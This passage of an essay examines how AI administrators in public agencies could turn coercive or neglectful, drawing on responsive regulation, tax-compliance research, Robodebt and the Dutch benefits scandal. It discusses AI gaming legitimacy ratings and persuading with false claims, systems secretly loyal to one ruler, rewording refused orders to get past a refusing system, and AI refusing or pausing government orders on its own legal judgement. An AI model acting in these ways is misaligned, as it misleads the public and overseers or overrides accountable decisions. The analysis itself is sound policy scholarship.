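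Parker gives two reasons why this order might work. A company that cares only about money does better by cooperating early, because resistance leads to heavier penalties. And people who might resent an immediate penalty are more likely to accept a later one as legitimate if the regulator tried talking first. The theory assumes that most people and companies have mixed motives, so a manager who agrees to talk only to avoid a fine may come to feel responsible for the problem.

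Persuasion needs a credible threat behind it. *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) explains that mild measures should work as long as the regulator is able and willing to impose a severe one. The regulator must also listen. In Valerie Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (2007), an official fully explains the disapproval, pays attention to opposing arguments, and escalates when the person makes no genuine effort to comply. Someone who tries and fails should therefore get help instead of a heavier penalty.

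When an agency starts with persuasion, people who weigh the gain from breaking a rule against the penalty can profit until they are caught. Suppose a landlord saves $400 a year by skipping a safety check, and inspectors catch one in five offenders each year. If the first breach brings only a warning, he can skip the check until they catch him, which takes five years on average and saves him $2,000. A warning might still be the right response to a late form. But a faulty boiler could kill a tenant during those five years, so an agency should start higher up the pyramid when a single breach can do irreversible harm.

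### Does escalation work?

Evidence for escalation comes from pollution control in the United States, where regulators treat plants with a record of serious violations more harshly. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) modelled how plants decide whether to invest in cleaner equipment. They estimated that if regulators stopped escalating but total fines stayed the same, pollution damage would rise by 164 per cent. To keep damage at its current level without escalation, regulators would have to raise fines by 519 per cent.

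These figures are estimates from a model, since nobody abolished escalation to measure the effect. The plants in the model respond to costs, much as people do in Becker's model, so the result supports saving the harshest treatment for repeat offenders, but not the theory's claim that persuasion makes people more willing to comply.

A more direct test of the theory gave weaker results. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, asked firms how a regulator had reacted to them at each stage of an investigation. They found little evidence that the regulator answered cooperation with leniency and resistance with toughness. Where it did, they found slight evidence that firms behaved better, but the firms' attitudes didn't improve. A more conciliatory approach, based on repairing harm, was associated with better attitudes but not better behaviour.

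Parker and Nielsen's study of Australia's competition regulator was more encouraging. It found that firms which saw the regulator as both strong and fair managed compliance better and had better attitudes towards it. But only a minority of firms saw the regulator that way, and firms that already took compliance seriously may have been more likely to think well of it.

Critics worry that powerful companies will use negotiation to avoid enforcement. Ayres and Braithwaite expected this problem and wanted public interest groups to take part in the negotiations. The debt agency deals with individuals who have little power over it, so its main danger is that people will agree to pay during a friendly conversation without understanding that they could refuse. *Responsive Regulation, Risk, and Rules* (Freedman, 2011) argues that in tax, trust and conversation need legal structures and administrative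 safeguards behind them. Otherwise, taxpayers won't see the process as fair, and responsive regulation will fail.

Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, notes that the pyramid also requires a "big stick" at the top, which is expensive and demands a lot of the state. An AI administrator would make the lower steps much cheaper, because software can explain a rule to thousands of people at once. It would reduce costs less at the top, where the agency still needs courts and lawyers.

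### The slippery slope account of tax compliance

Psychologists who study tax have a related theory about when threats help and when they do damage. *Enforced versus voluntary tax compliance* (Kirchler, Hoelzl and Wahl, 2008) explains compliance by the authority's power, meaning how well taxpayers think it can detect and punish evasion, and by their trust that it is benevolent and works for the common good. Where both are low, most people evade. An authority can raise compliance by increasing either, but power produces "enforced" compliance, out of fear, while trust produces "voluntary" compliance, out of a sense of duty.

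On this account, increasing either power or trust has the most effect when the other is low. If people trusted an authority completely, more audits would make no difference because everyone would pay anyway.

Kirchler and colleagues called the theory the "slippery slope" because compliance is stable only under perfect power or perfect trust. No real authority has either, so compliance can slide. If taxpayers lose trust, they may see a routine audit as an accusation and feel justified in hiding income. The authority then audits them more thoroughly, which they take as proof that it is against them. Trust can recover, but Kirchler and colleagues think it is harder to gain than to lose.

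Honest taxpayers may trust a tax authority more when it catches people who cheat, and very low fines may make it look weak. But Kirchler and colleagues expect trust to fall when fines are enormous, or when the authority fines people who misunderstood an unclear law. An AI administrator could easily help an authority detect more mistakes without helping it tell honest mistakes from fraud. If their theory is right, taxpayers would then comply more out of fear and less out of duty.

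### An experiment in 44 countries

*Trust and Power as Determinants of Tax Compliance across 44 Nations* (Batrancea, Nichita and colleagues, 2019) tested the theory on 14,509 students. Each imagined running a business in an invented country, Varosia. The researchers randomly varied whether the authorities there were transparent, helpful and trusted, and whether they were good at catching tax evaders and fined them heavily. The students then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 9. The table gives the estimates for men of average age in the study. Women said they were somewhat more willing to comply and less willing to evade.

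| Statement | Low trust, low power | High trust, low power | Low trust, high power | High trust, high power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I would pay my tax | 4.86 | 6.29 | 6.50 | 7.56 |
| I would pay out of duty | 5.48 | 6.33 | 5.22 | 6.55 |
| I would pay out of fear | 3.70 | 3.77 | 6.33 | 6.18 |
| I would evade tax in specific situations | 5.86 | 5.30 | 5.59 | 4.88 |

Trust and power each made people more willing to pay taxes, and people were most willing when both were high. Trust had this effect in all 44 countries, and power in all except Pakistan. The combined effect was slightly smaller than the sum of the two separate effects, although Batrancea and colleagues had expected power to work better when trust was high.

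The second row matters most for choosing an order of responses. Power slightly reduced people's sense of duty when trust was low and increased it slightly when trust was high. This fits the idea that an authority should earn some trust before it threatens anyone. But the effects were only about a quarter of a point on a nine-point scale, and in 31 countries power had no significant effect on the sense of duty when trust was low.

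The experiment is weaker evidence about real taxpayers. Most participants were economics or business students in their late teens or early twenties, and none of them paid tax in Varosia. Some questions also nearly repeated the description. For example, participants who had just read that evaders faced heavy fines were asked whether they would pay because the punishments were severe, so it's not surprising that they agreed more.

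The last row is probably closer to behaviour, because its questions were about particular temptations, such as a customer who pays in cash and doesn't want an invoice. On these questions, trust reduced evasion about twice as much as power did, but the differences were small. Trust, power, age and sex together explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

Later studies used people who do pay business taxes. *A self-employed taxpayer experimental study on trust, power, and tax compliance* (2022) tested similar scenarios on 2,786 self-employed people in eleven countries, and its results also supported the theory. Dimitras, Fourlas and colleagues (2025), in *Drivers of tax compliance*, surveyed the owners of 1,761 very small Greek firms. Owners who trusted the tax authority were more likely to say they paid out of duty, and those who saw it as coercive were more likely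 to say they paid because they had to. The survey can't show whether the owners' views of the authority or their reasons for paying came first, and nobody checked how much tax they paid.

Dimitras and colleagues also report that the Greek tax authority carried out more than half a million audits between 2016 and 2020 and demanded €10.45 billion, but collected less than a tenth of it. An AI system that found more unpaid tax in Greece might therefore mostly add to the unpaid demands.

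Another criticism is that the theory doesn't tell an authority how to gain trust. *The slippery slope framework* (Mardhiah, Miranti and Tanton, 2023) points out that most tests measure trust and power but leave out most of the factors that might produce them. Researchers could create a trusted authority in the experiments by describing one, but a real agency has to change how it behaves. In the policing trials, even officers who clearly treated people better did little to make their department seem more legitimate.

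### Escalation rules for software

An official who follows the pyramid can usually tell whether someone is defiant, confused or unable to pay, but software may have only a record of the unpaid bill. If the debt agency simply set its system to increase the pressure on anyone who hadn't paid, the system would treat someone who never got the letter the same as someone who read it and refused to pay.

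It would also concentrate penalties on people who owe nothing, because they have the best reason to refuse. Under policy C, the agency rightly bills 8,000 people and wrongly bills 200. Suppose, more realistically than before, that 5 per cent of the first group and half of the second refuse to pay. Then 400 people who owe the money refuse, along with 100 who don't. Only 2.4 per cent of the bills were wrongful, but 20 per cent of the people facing the next step owe nothing. A system that still applied the 2.4 per cent error rate at that step would greatly underestimate the risk of penalising someone wrongly, just as the penalties become heavier.

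Before each step up the pyramid, the system should therefore check the debt again and confirm that the person received the earlier messages, can afford to pay and has no pending appeal. Disputing a bill shouldn't count as resistance, or the system would punish people for using their right to object.

The agency can make it easier for the system to soften a response than to escalate it. For example, it could let the system withdraw a penalty or offer more time to pay on its own, but require an official to approve any step that could make someone lose her home or business. If the system is lenient by mistake, the agency can usually still collect the debt later, whereas a refund may come too late for someone who has already lost her home.

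## How the wrong objective produces coercive rule

The wrong objective can lead an AI administrator into coercive rule in three ways. If its goal is to save money, it may make people disprove debts it can't prove. If its goal is to seem legitimate, it may learn to win approval without treating anyone better. If its only goal is to obey whoever is in charge, it will carry out orders that a human official might have refused. The first has already happened in Australia and the Netherlands, with much simpler software. Researchers have found evidence for parts of the second, and the third is still a prediction.

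### How Robodebt calculated debts

In 2015 the Australian government adopted a set of welfare measures that it expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from Robodebt, a scheme to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their wages. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), from the official inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, explains how the scheme differed from earlier practice.

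For years, officials had compared welfare and tax records and picked out about 20,000 files a year with the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer then checked each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. The plan for Robodebt covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years. Checking that many by hand would have used up much of the money, so the department automated the work and tried to keep staff out of it.

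The software estimated people's income by averaging. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a tax year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. Robodebt would have handled her case in five steps:

1. The software obtained the annual wages that her employer had reported to the tax office, $26,000.
2. It compared this with the wages she had declared to the welfare agency, which were zero, and recorded a discrepancy.
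3. A letter told her to go online and explain the difference.
4. If she didn't reply, couldn't explain it or simply confirmed that $26,000 was right, the software spread the money evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. She now appeared to have earned $1,000 in each of 26 fortnights.
5. The software recalculated her benefits as if she had earned $1,000 in every fortnight she claimed, and the agency demanded the difference.

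If her benefit was $500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for each dollar she earned above $100, the averaged figures would entitle her to only $50 a fortnight. She would get a bill for $5,850 ($450 for each of 13 fortnights), and possibly a 10 per cent penalty, even though she owed nothing.

Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight, because the payments were meant to support people when they needed help. Averaging earnings over a longer period gives the right figure for someone with a steady wage, but many people on benefits have irregular work.

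### Making people disprove the debt

The agency had the power to ask employers for exact figures. Under Robodebt, it left people to find the evidence themselves, sometimes from five years earlier, although its website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business. Staff also left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to force people to respond online.

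Many people never replied to the agency, which wrote to former claimants at old addresses. Only about 40 per cent of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the agency had good reason to expect silence, yet it counted a person's silence as evidence against her. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia judge put the government's unlawful demands against about 433,000 people at $1.763 billion or more. The government collected about $751 million of this from 381,000 of them. Because nearly nine in ten people paid at least something, a system that treated payment as a sign of compliance would have recorded a great success, even though the demands had no proper legal basis.

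Some people in the wider scheme really had been overpaid, and the agency had worked out many of their debts from payslips and bank statements. That doesn't excuse the averaging, because the earlier manual checks could have found the same debts, though more slowly.

### How far the savings target was to blame

The savings target explains much of the design. Having officers check each case would have cost money and found fewer debts. The department also assumed that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies meant as many debts. But a discrepancy isn't always an overpayment, and the Royal Commission thought the 20,000 files already reviewed each year had probably yielded most of the money.

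The target doesn't fully explain what happened. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Officials then left averaging out of the proposal that went to Cabinet, which stated falsely that the new approach wouldn't change how the agency assessed income. If ministers had read and heeded the legal warning, the same target would have led to a smaller scheme or a public argument about changing the law. In *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading colleagues who were preparing the proposal, and another by misleading the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people.

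Political attitudes mattered too. The minister responsible described himself as a "strong welfare cop on the beat", but the Royal Commission found that welfare fraud was minuscule. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) concludes that even simple automated systems can encode prejudice, in this case the idea that claimants are probably cheating.

Several bodies could have stopped the scheme. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department corrected those cases and didn't appeal, but it kept averaging for everyone else. Because the tribunal didn't publish these decisions, other people had no easy way to learn of them. The Ombudsman investigated in 2017 but chose not to question the legal basis of averaging, and ministers then cited its report as proof that Robodebt was lawful. The government didn't stop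 raising debts solely from averages until November 2019, after its own Solicitor-General had advised that averages alone couldn't establish a debt.

The government later refunded the money and cancelled the unpaid debts. It also agreed to pay $112 million to settle a class action, and the court approved the settlement in 2021. The judge saw little evidence at the time that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. After more evidence emerged, new applicants challenged the settlement as unfair. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the court approved a second settlement in June 2026 for another $475 million in compensation.

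Robodebt even failed to save money. Minister Shorten quotes the Royal Commission's estimate that the scheme cost about $971 million and made a net loss of about $565 million (Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*).

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority, which paid parents a childcare allowance, wrongly treated thousands of them as fraudsters, often over small mistakes such as sending in a document late. According to DutchNews.nl (2023), parents had to repay sums that could reach tens of thousands of euros, and they could not appeal or apply for debt relief.

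In *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a Dutch parliamentary committee concluded that officials had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and that "an administrative error without malicious intent" could be enough to trigger a fraud investigation, according to AP. The government resigned in January 2021.

Social workers also removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The tax office admitted that it had subjected 11,000 people to extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality.

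A second parliamentary inquiry examined how this happened. As NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) explains, stricter fraud laws led agencies to act more harshly against mistakes that were often innocent. Budget cuts and the move to online services also left people with less help filling in forms, so an agency could cause the errors it then punished. Parliament had passed the strict laws, so a system that simply followed legislation might have repeated part of the injustice.

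The Australian agency wanted to recover money, whereas the main aim in the Netherlands was to catch fraud. If officials judge an agency by how much fraud it detects, the agency has a reason to call an honest mistake fraud and little reason to check whether it was.

Repairing the damage has also been difficult. The government promised each affected family at least €30,000. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, June 2026) describes a newspaper investigation which found that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation although they weren't victims. At €30,000 each, that comes to €600 million. Wrongly paying someone is much less harmful than wrongly taking her savings, but the mistake shows how hard it is to establish years later who suffered.

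### Coercion without advanced AI

Robodebt used arithmetic that a clerk could do on paper. In the Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *Robodebt Needed More AI, Not Less* (2023), its director, Anton van den Hengel, notes that the scheme involved no AI, just human decisions applied at scale. The Dutch tax authority did use a risk model that learned from past cases to choose which applications to check, as Amnesty International described in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), but it was a modest statistical tool by today's standards. Officials and legislators were responsible for the harsh repayment rules.

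An agency can therefore coerce people on a large scale without a powerful system, as long as it has a rule that favours the agency when the facts are unclear and a cheap way to apply that rule to everyone.

Van den Hengel's title suggests that better technology would have helped, and in one respect it might have. A modern system could read payslips, notice that someone worked for only half the year and drop the case. Whether it would do so depends on what the agency rewards. If rewarded for money collected, it might learn which people pay without arguing and send them the most doubtful bills. Robodebt's mistakes were so crude that newspapers were reporting them widely within four months of the full launch. A system that wrote a plausible explanation for each false debt could be harder to expose. This is a prediction about a more capable system, since neither scheme chose its victims by how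 likely they were to argue.

### Would a better target have helped?

One reply is that the government should have chosen a better target. Robodebt resembled policy A in the debt agency example, which collected the most money by billing people who owed nothing. An objective that counted only proven debts and treated each wrongful debt as a loss would have made averaging unattractive. The agency could also have reversed the default and claimed nothing for any fortnight for which it lacked evidence.

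Counting net savings instead of gross savings would have been a weaker remedy. Robodebt looks terrible on that measure now because the government had to repay $751 million that had previously counted as a gain. But if nobody had sued, an official could have pointed to that money as evidence of success.

Several recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme would make a bad target harder to adopt. Agencies should document the assumptions behind expected savings and show them to the finance department. They generally shouldn't pursue a debt while someone is disputing it. They should also publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them.

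These measures address a problem that a better formula can't solve. Officials willing to hide legal advice can also hide error rates. If the expected savings are already in the budget, a minister who accepts a more accurate target has to find the missing money somewhere else. A better target would have prevented much of the harm only if someone outside the department could have checked the figures behind it.

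### Fair procedures that pacify people

After a scandal like Robodebt, an agency might decide to score its system on whether people regard it as legitimate. Perceived legitimacy is also a proxy, although it seems a kinder target than savings. A system can make people see it as more legitimate without becoming so.

In *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005), the psychologist Robert MacCoun accepts that people care deeply about a fair process, even when they lose. But he worries that authorities can use respectful treatment and a chance to speak as an easy way to distract people from unjust results.

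One of MacCoun's examples comes from an American court. Two lawyers had agreed on a settlement, but the plaintiff's lawyer feared that the client would refuse it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on a robe, took her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. She told her story and accepted the settlement. She may have been glad of the chance to speak, and the terms may have been good, but nothing she said could affect them. In another example, an insurance executive asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings with customers more formal so that fewer of them would contest their claims.

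An experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), described by MacCoun, tested what happens when people can comment only after a decision has been made. An experimenter set students a demanding workload. Some had no chance to comment. Others commented on a tentative decision, and the experimenter then reduced their workload. He told a third group that the decision was final but that he would welcome their views. After listening, he calmly repeated the decision.

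The third group still rated the process as fairer than the silent students did, and felt they had more control. The students who spoke before the decision gave the highest ratings, but they also got less work, so their ratings don't isolate the effect of speaking. Comparing the third group with the silent one is cleaner, because both got the demanding workload. It shows that a hearing can improve an authority's ratings even when the authority openly says the hearing will change nothing.

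Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, write that people who have a say tend to think they will get what they want. A claimant who has just told a sympathetic chatbot about her problem may therefore wait for a good result instead of calling a lawyer.

### Why an agency might want to pacify people

An agency could gain from faking fair treatment even though the evidence that fair treatment makes people obey rules is weak, because it can also dissuade them from challenging decisions. On this, MacCoun cites evidence about what people actually did. In federal courts in nine American states, people in civil disputes could accept an arbitrator's award or reject it and go to trial. Their choice was more strongly associated with how fair they thought the process was than with the size of the award. A survey of 996 people who had lost their jobs found that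 their treatment at the time of dismissal was the strongest correlate of whether they sued. The researchers estimated that employers could have saved $13,200 per dismissal by making people feel they had been treated honestly and respectfully.

These are correlations, and honest, respectful treatment is good in itself. But an agency makes a mistake when it counts a decision as a success because nobody challenged it. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 100 claims. If the refusal letter is blunt, 60 of the claimants appeal and win, but if it is warm and thanks them for their patience, only 20 do. Appeals fall by two-thirds and satisfaction probably rises, but 40 more people go without money the agency owes them.

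Fair procedures can't pacify everyone. In an experiment MacCoun describes, people who had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent thought a conviction was unfair however fair the trial had been. An empty hearing is therefore most likely to pacify people who can't tell whether the decision is right. Many people with a Robodebt couldn't tell, because the notices didn't explain how the agency had calculated the debt.

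A hearing can be useless even when nobody intends to mislead the public. Eric Gordon (2026), in *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust*, draws on nearly two decades of helping local governments consult the public. In his experience, they reliably gather people's opinions but are then disinclined to act on them. An agency that adds a chatbot to collect objections could end up ignoring them too.

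### High approval without democratic rule

A survey in China shows how perceived legitimacy can differ from a right to rule, at least on a democratic account of that right. Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,899 residents of Guangzhou for *Perceptions of police legitimacy and its influencing factors*. They found that perceived legitimacy was more strongly associated with how well people thought the police did their job than with fair procedures. If that association is causal, a police force could raise its perceived legitimacy by becoming more effective, without giving anyone a vote or a better hearing. An instrumentalist might accept the greater effectiveness as a reason to think the police more legitimate, but a democrat would say that it can't replace authorization.

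Answers to such surveys may also reflect fear. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, note that over 90 per cent of people typically express support for the government when researchers ask directly. They instead used a list experiment, in which each participant sees a list of statements and reports only how many she agrees with. Half the participants, chosen at random, get a list with one extra, sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' average totals gives the share of people who agree with that statement, without revealing anyone's answer. Support measured this way was between 50 and 70 per cent.

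The lower figures still suggest that many people sincerely support the government. But an AI administrator scored on direct questions could raise its score by becoming more coercive and frightening. If claimants believe that their answers affect their benefits, many will say they are satisfied even if they aren't.

### What AI can do to people's beliefs

A language model could also raise perceived legitimacy by arguing for the agency. The best evidence on how this might work comes from research on political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 participants.

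Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Both had larger effects than using a bigger model or tailoring arguments to the individual. They seemed to work largely by making the model present more information, but where they made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make its claims less accurate.

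That trade-off matters for an agency that trains a system to raise its approval ratings. If confident claims persuade people and some of those claims are false, training for persuasion can increase the number of false claims, even when nobody has told the system to deceive people.

The experiments didn't involve a government agency or a decision about anyone's own money. Someone who changes her mind about a distant political issue may be much harder to persuade that she owes $5,850. The claim that an AI administrator could talk large numbers of people into accepting unjust demands is therefore an extrapolation, though the administrator would have an incentive to try as soon as the agency rewarded it for being believed.

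### Checking belief against treatment

The natural safeguard is for an outside body to measure whether the agency deserves its ratings. MacCoun suggests comparing what people believe about a procedure with what it does. The outside body could recheck a random sample of cases to see whether satisfaction rose while errors stayed the same. It could also count how often a claimant's statement changed the decision. If 10,000 hearings changed no decisions, either the first decisions were extraordinarily accurate or the hearings were a formality.

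The agency should also keep approval ratings out of the system's training. Surveys can still reveal problems, such as letters that nobody understands, and they do this more reliably if the system isn't rewarded for high scores.

An auditor needs access to evidence as well as independence. Australia's Ombudsman was independent, but officials withheld the 2014 legal advice and then gave a false explanation of it. The Ombudsman's report made an unlawful scheme look lawful. The Royal Commission therefore recommended a legal duty on agencies to help the Ombudsman's investigations and a stronger power to obtain information. An auditor of an AI administrator would similarly need direct access to its instructions, training data and case files, because a summary from the agency could omit the crucial document.

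### Officials whose refusal limits rulers

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers, clerks and tax inspectors can refuse, delay, resign or tell a journalist. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this limit on power. If AI systems could do the work of officials and soldiers, a head of government could use systems that obey one person in place of people who might refuse.

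Davidson and colleagues worry most about armed forces, because a leader with loyal military robots wouldn't need soldiers to seize power. But they also expect loyal AI in civilian government to make it easier to watch, censor and target opponents. An AI administrator could contribute through decisions that might each look routine, such as auditing the ruler's critics and delaying their permits.

They describe two other dangers. Someone could secretly train a system to serve them while it appeared to serve the public, and a few senior people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. All of this is a forecast. No one has yet staged a coup with an AI workforce, and the argument depends on systems that can replace most of the people a state relies on.

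A simplified calculation shows why replacing officials with AI could matter so much. Suppose an unlawful order needs 200 officials to carry it out, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.98 to the power of 200, or less than 2 per cent. If 200 copies of one AI system do the work instead, and all of them react to the order in the same way, a 2 per cent chance that the system refuses leaves a 98 per cent chance that the order is carried out.

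Real officials are much less independent than this. They share a workplace culture, fear for their jobs and notice when colleagues keep quiet. Robodebt lasted four years even though the department's lawyers had objected at the start. The Royal Commission found that a lawyer who advised in favour of averaging in 2017 had done so under pressure. Human refusal is an unreliable protection, especially when the victims are unpopular and each official sees only a small part of the harm.

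### Systems that refuse unlawful orders

If developers can train an AI system to be loyal to a ruler, they can presumably train it to be loyal to the law. On a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, Davidson proposed giving work to AI systems that follow the law and the organization's rules and report suspicious activity to several powerful people. Such systems might do better than human officials because they have no career to protect. In the example above, a system that refused 98 per cent of unlawful orders would match the 200 officials.

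However, a ruler could reword a refused order and try again. If each attempt had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be about 64 per cent. A human official who had refused once would remember it and might warn others. An AI system therefore has to record and report unlawful orders as well as refuse them, and the records must go to people whom the ruler can't dismiss.

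The system also has to determine what the law is. During Robodebt, the Department of Social Services had one legal opinion that cast doubt on income averaging and a later one that supported it. A system that relied on the department's latest advice would have continued to send demands. To avoid this, it would have had to check the statute, find that benefits depended on actual fortnightly income, and refuse to act on the advice until a court or an independent lawyer had resolved the conflict.

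A system that refused orders whenever it had doubts could block lawful policies, and an elected government would be right to object if a developer's view of the law overrode its own. One compromise is to let the system pause only actions that would seriously harm someone, and have a court decide quickly whether they can go ahead.

A determined government could also retrain the system, replace it or change the law. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties and want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. Different suppliers' systems are less likely to share a flaw or hidden instruction. Using several suppliers offers less protection if one minister can choose which system handles each case.

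The most cautious option is to keep people in some of the jobs that a ruler would need for coercion. An agency could let software calculate a debt but require officials from two separate bodies to approve freezing a bank account or evicting someone. That would be slower, and the officials might still approve something unjust. But the ruler would have to persuade people who could refuse and could tell others what they had been asked to do.

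## How the wrong objective produces neglect

After a scandal like Robodebt, an agency may rewrite its system's objective to prevent another wrongful demand. If the new objective is to minimize complaints, the system can meet it by doing less, as policy B did when it left nine-tenths of the debt uncollected. Uncollected debt costs every taxpayer a little. But when a rule protects particular people, such as tenants or restaurant workers, they suffer most of the harm if the system does too little to enforce it.

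A system can also neglect people by trying to make its procedure perfect. Suppose 1,000 tenants a month report dangerous boilers to a housing inspectorate. The inspectorate has told its software to prepare each case so thoroughly that no landlord could win an appeal, and at that standard the software can finish only 600 cases a month. After a year, 4,800 reports are still waiting, but the inspectorate has done very well by its own measure because landlords have won almost no appeals.

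### How cooperation decays

Rules that nobody enforces can also lose the support of people who would willingly follow them. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach showed how this happens in a 2006 experiment that let people choose whether to be subject to penalties. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes the experiment in full.

Eighty-four people played 30 rounds of a public goods game. At the start of each round, every player joined either a group whose members could penalize and reward each other or a group whose members couldn't. Players received 20 units of money and decided how much to put into their group's common pot, which grew by 60 per cent before the members shared it equally. They then saw what everyone had given. They also had another 20 units, which they could keep or, in the group with penalties and rewards, spend on each other. Each unit spent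 on a penalty took three units from its target, and each unit spent on a reward gave its target one.

If everyone in a group of ten puts 20 units into a shared pot, the pot grows from 200 to 320 and each member gets 32. If one member keeps her 20, the pot grows from 180 to 288 and each member gets 28.8, which leaves her with 48.8. By free riding, or sharing in a benefit without contributing to it, she gains 16.8 units and each of the others loses 3.2. If all ten free ride, each has only 20. Six of the others can cancel her gain by spending one unit each on penalties, which together take 18 units from her.

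| | Group with sanctions | Group without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Players who chose it in round 1 | 36.9% | 63.1% |
| Average contribution in round 1, out of 20 | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| Average earnings in round 1 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Players who chose it in round 30 | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| Average contribution in round 30, out of 20 | 19.4 | 0 |
| Share of their money that players contributed over all rounds | 91.4% | 14.4% |

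In the first round, free riders in the group without sanctions earned more than anyone else, and in the second round more players copied them. The pot shrank, and free riders' earnings fell with it. From the fifth round on, people who contributed a lot in the group with sanctions earned more than free riders in the other group, and players gradually moved to the group with sanctions.

The gap between the two groups partly reflects who joined them, since generous players were more likely to choose the group with sanctions at the start. But people also changed their behaviour after they moved. About 80 per cent of those who switched to the group with sanctions raised their contribution at once, and 27 per cent went from giving nothing to giving everything. Meanwhile, 71 per cent of those who moved the other way gave less.

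Players who received a penalty tended to give more in the next round, while those who received a reward did not. In one of Gürerk's later experiments, members of one group could only reward each other. Their contributions started fairly high but fell to low levels, apparently because cooperators mostly rewarded other cooperators. An AI administrator that only thanked people for following a rule might have the same problem.

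Players who chose sanctions earned less in the first round, mainly because of the penalties, so an administrator judged on early earnings would probably have scrapped sanctions. Penalties then became less common as cooperation spread. A low number of penalties can therefore mean that nearly everyone follows a rule, but it can also mean that nobody enforces it.

The experiment makes enforcement look easier than it is, because players always knew exactly what everyone had contributed. An agency with unreliable records would also penalize some people who did their share.

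### Who goes without protection

In the game, free riding costs every member of the group the same amount, but outside the laboratory some people lose far more than others. In *Underenforcement* (2006), the legal scholar Alexandra Natapoff treats a failure to enforce the law as a harm to particular groups. Legal protection is a public service, like schools or clean water, and the state can give some people much less of it.

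An AI administrator could neglect some people without any instruction to treat them differently. For example, a labour inspectorate's software might send inspectors wherever workers complain about unpaid wages. Workers who fear dismissal or deportation rarely complain, so inspectors would rarely visit their employers. The software would apply the same rule to every workplace and still leave the most vulnerable workers with the least protection.

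Past decisions can also mislead a system. In *Underenforcement as Unequal Protection*, Tuerkheimer argues that US authorities largely fail to enforce rape law and that bias pervades police decisions to drop investigations. Software trained on those decisions to choose which reports to pursue would probably drop similar ones. Tuerkheimer also objects that critics of the police have focused on excessive enforcement and overlooked the protection the state withholds.

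The same people often suffer both neglect and excessive punishment. Tuerkheimer (2018), discussing the legal scholar James Forman's account of crime policy, writes that the state did too little for marginalized citizens when they were victims of crime and punished them too much when they were offenders. Cutting all penalties would help with the excessive punishment but could make the neglect worse.

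People without protection may try to protect themselves. The Washington Post (2020) describes "Jay", a young man who carried a weapon in places he considered dangerous because he didn't trust the police to catch the people who had attacked him or to prevent another attack. More enforcement isn't always enough to stop this. Tankebe, in *Self-Help, Policing, and Procedural Justice*, surveyed 374 residents of Accra, Ghana, and found that trust in the police was among the best predictors of support for vigilante violence. He argues that unfair treatment by the police contributes to such support, as does weak policing, the usual explanation.

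Leniency isn't always neglect, however. Thomas (2024) points out that scholars have long debated whether citizens must obey the law but have often taken for granted that the state must enforce it. He cites prosecutors, who can't pursue every offence. For an AI administrator, leniency becomes neglect when anyone depends on the rule for protection. Tenants may die if it ignores a boiler safety law, whereas few people lose any protection when it ignores a loitering law.

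### Effectiveness and perceived legitimacy

An agency that fails to protect people may also lose their support. The National Academies' *The State of the Empirical Evidence* (2022) lists effectiveness as one of four pillars of police legitimacy, alongside lawfulness, procedural justice and a fair distribution of burdens and benefits. In the Guangzhou survey, effectiveness mattered more than fair procedures, but its importance varies from country to country.

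*Why do people cooperate with the police and criminal courts?* (2025) used nationally representative surveys from 30 countries in Europe and beyond. It found that procedural justice was consistently the strongest predictor of whether people saw the police as legitimate, and that it mattered most where people widely regarded the police as fair. *Legitimacy and cooperation with the police*, which used data from Africa, found that both procedural justice and effectiveness predicted legitimacy, but effectiveness had more influence.

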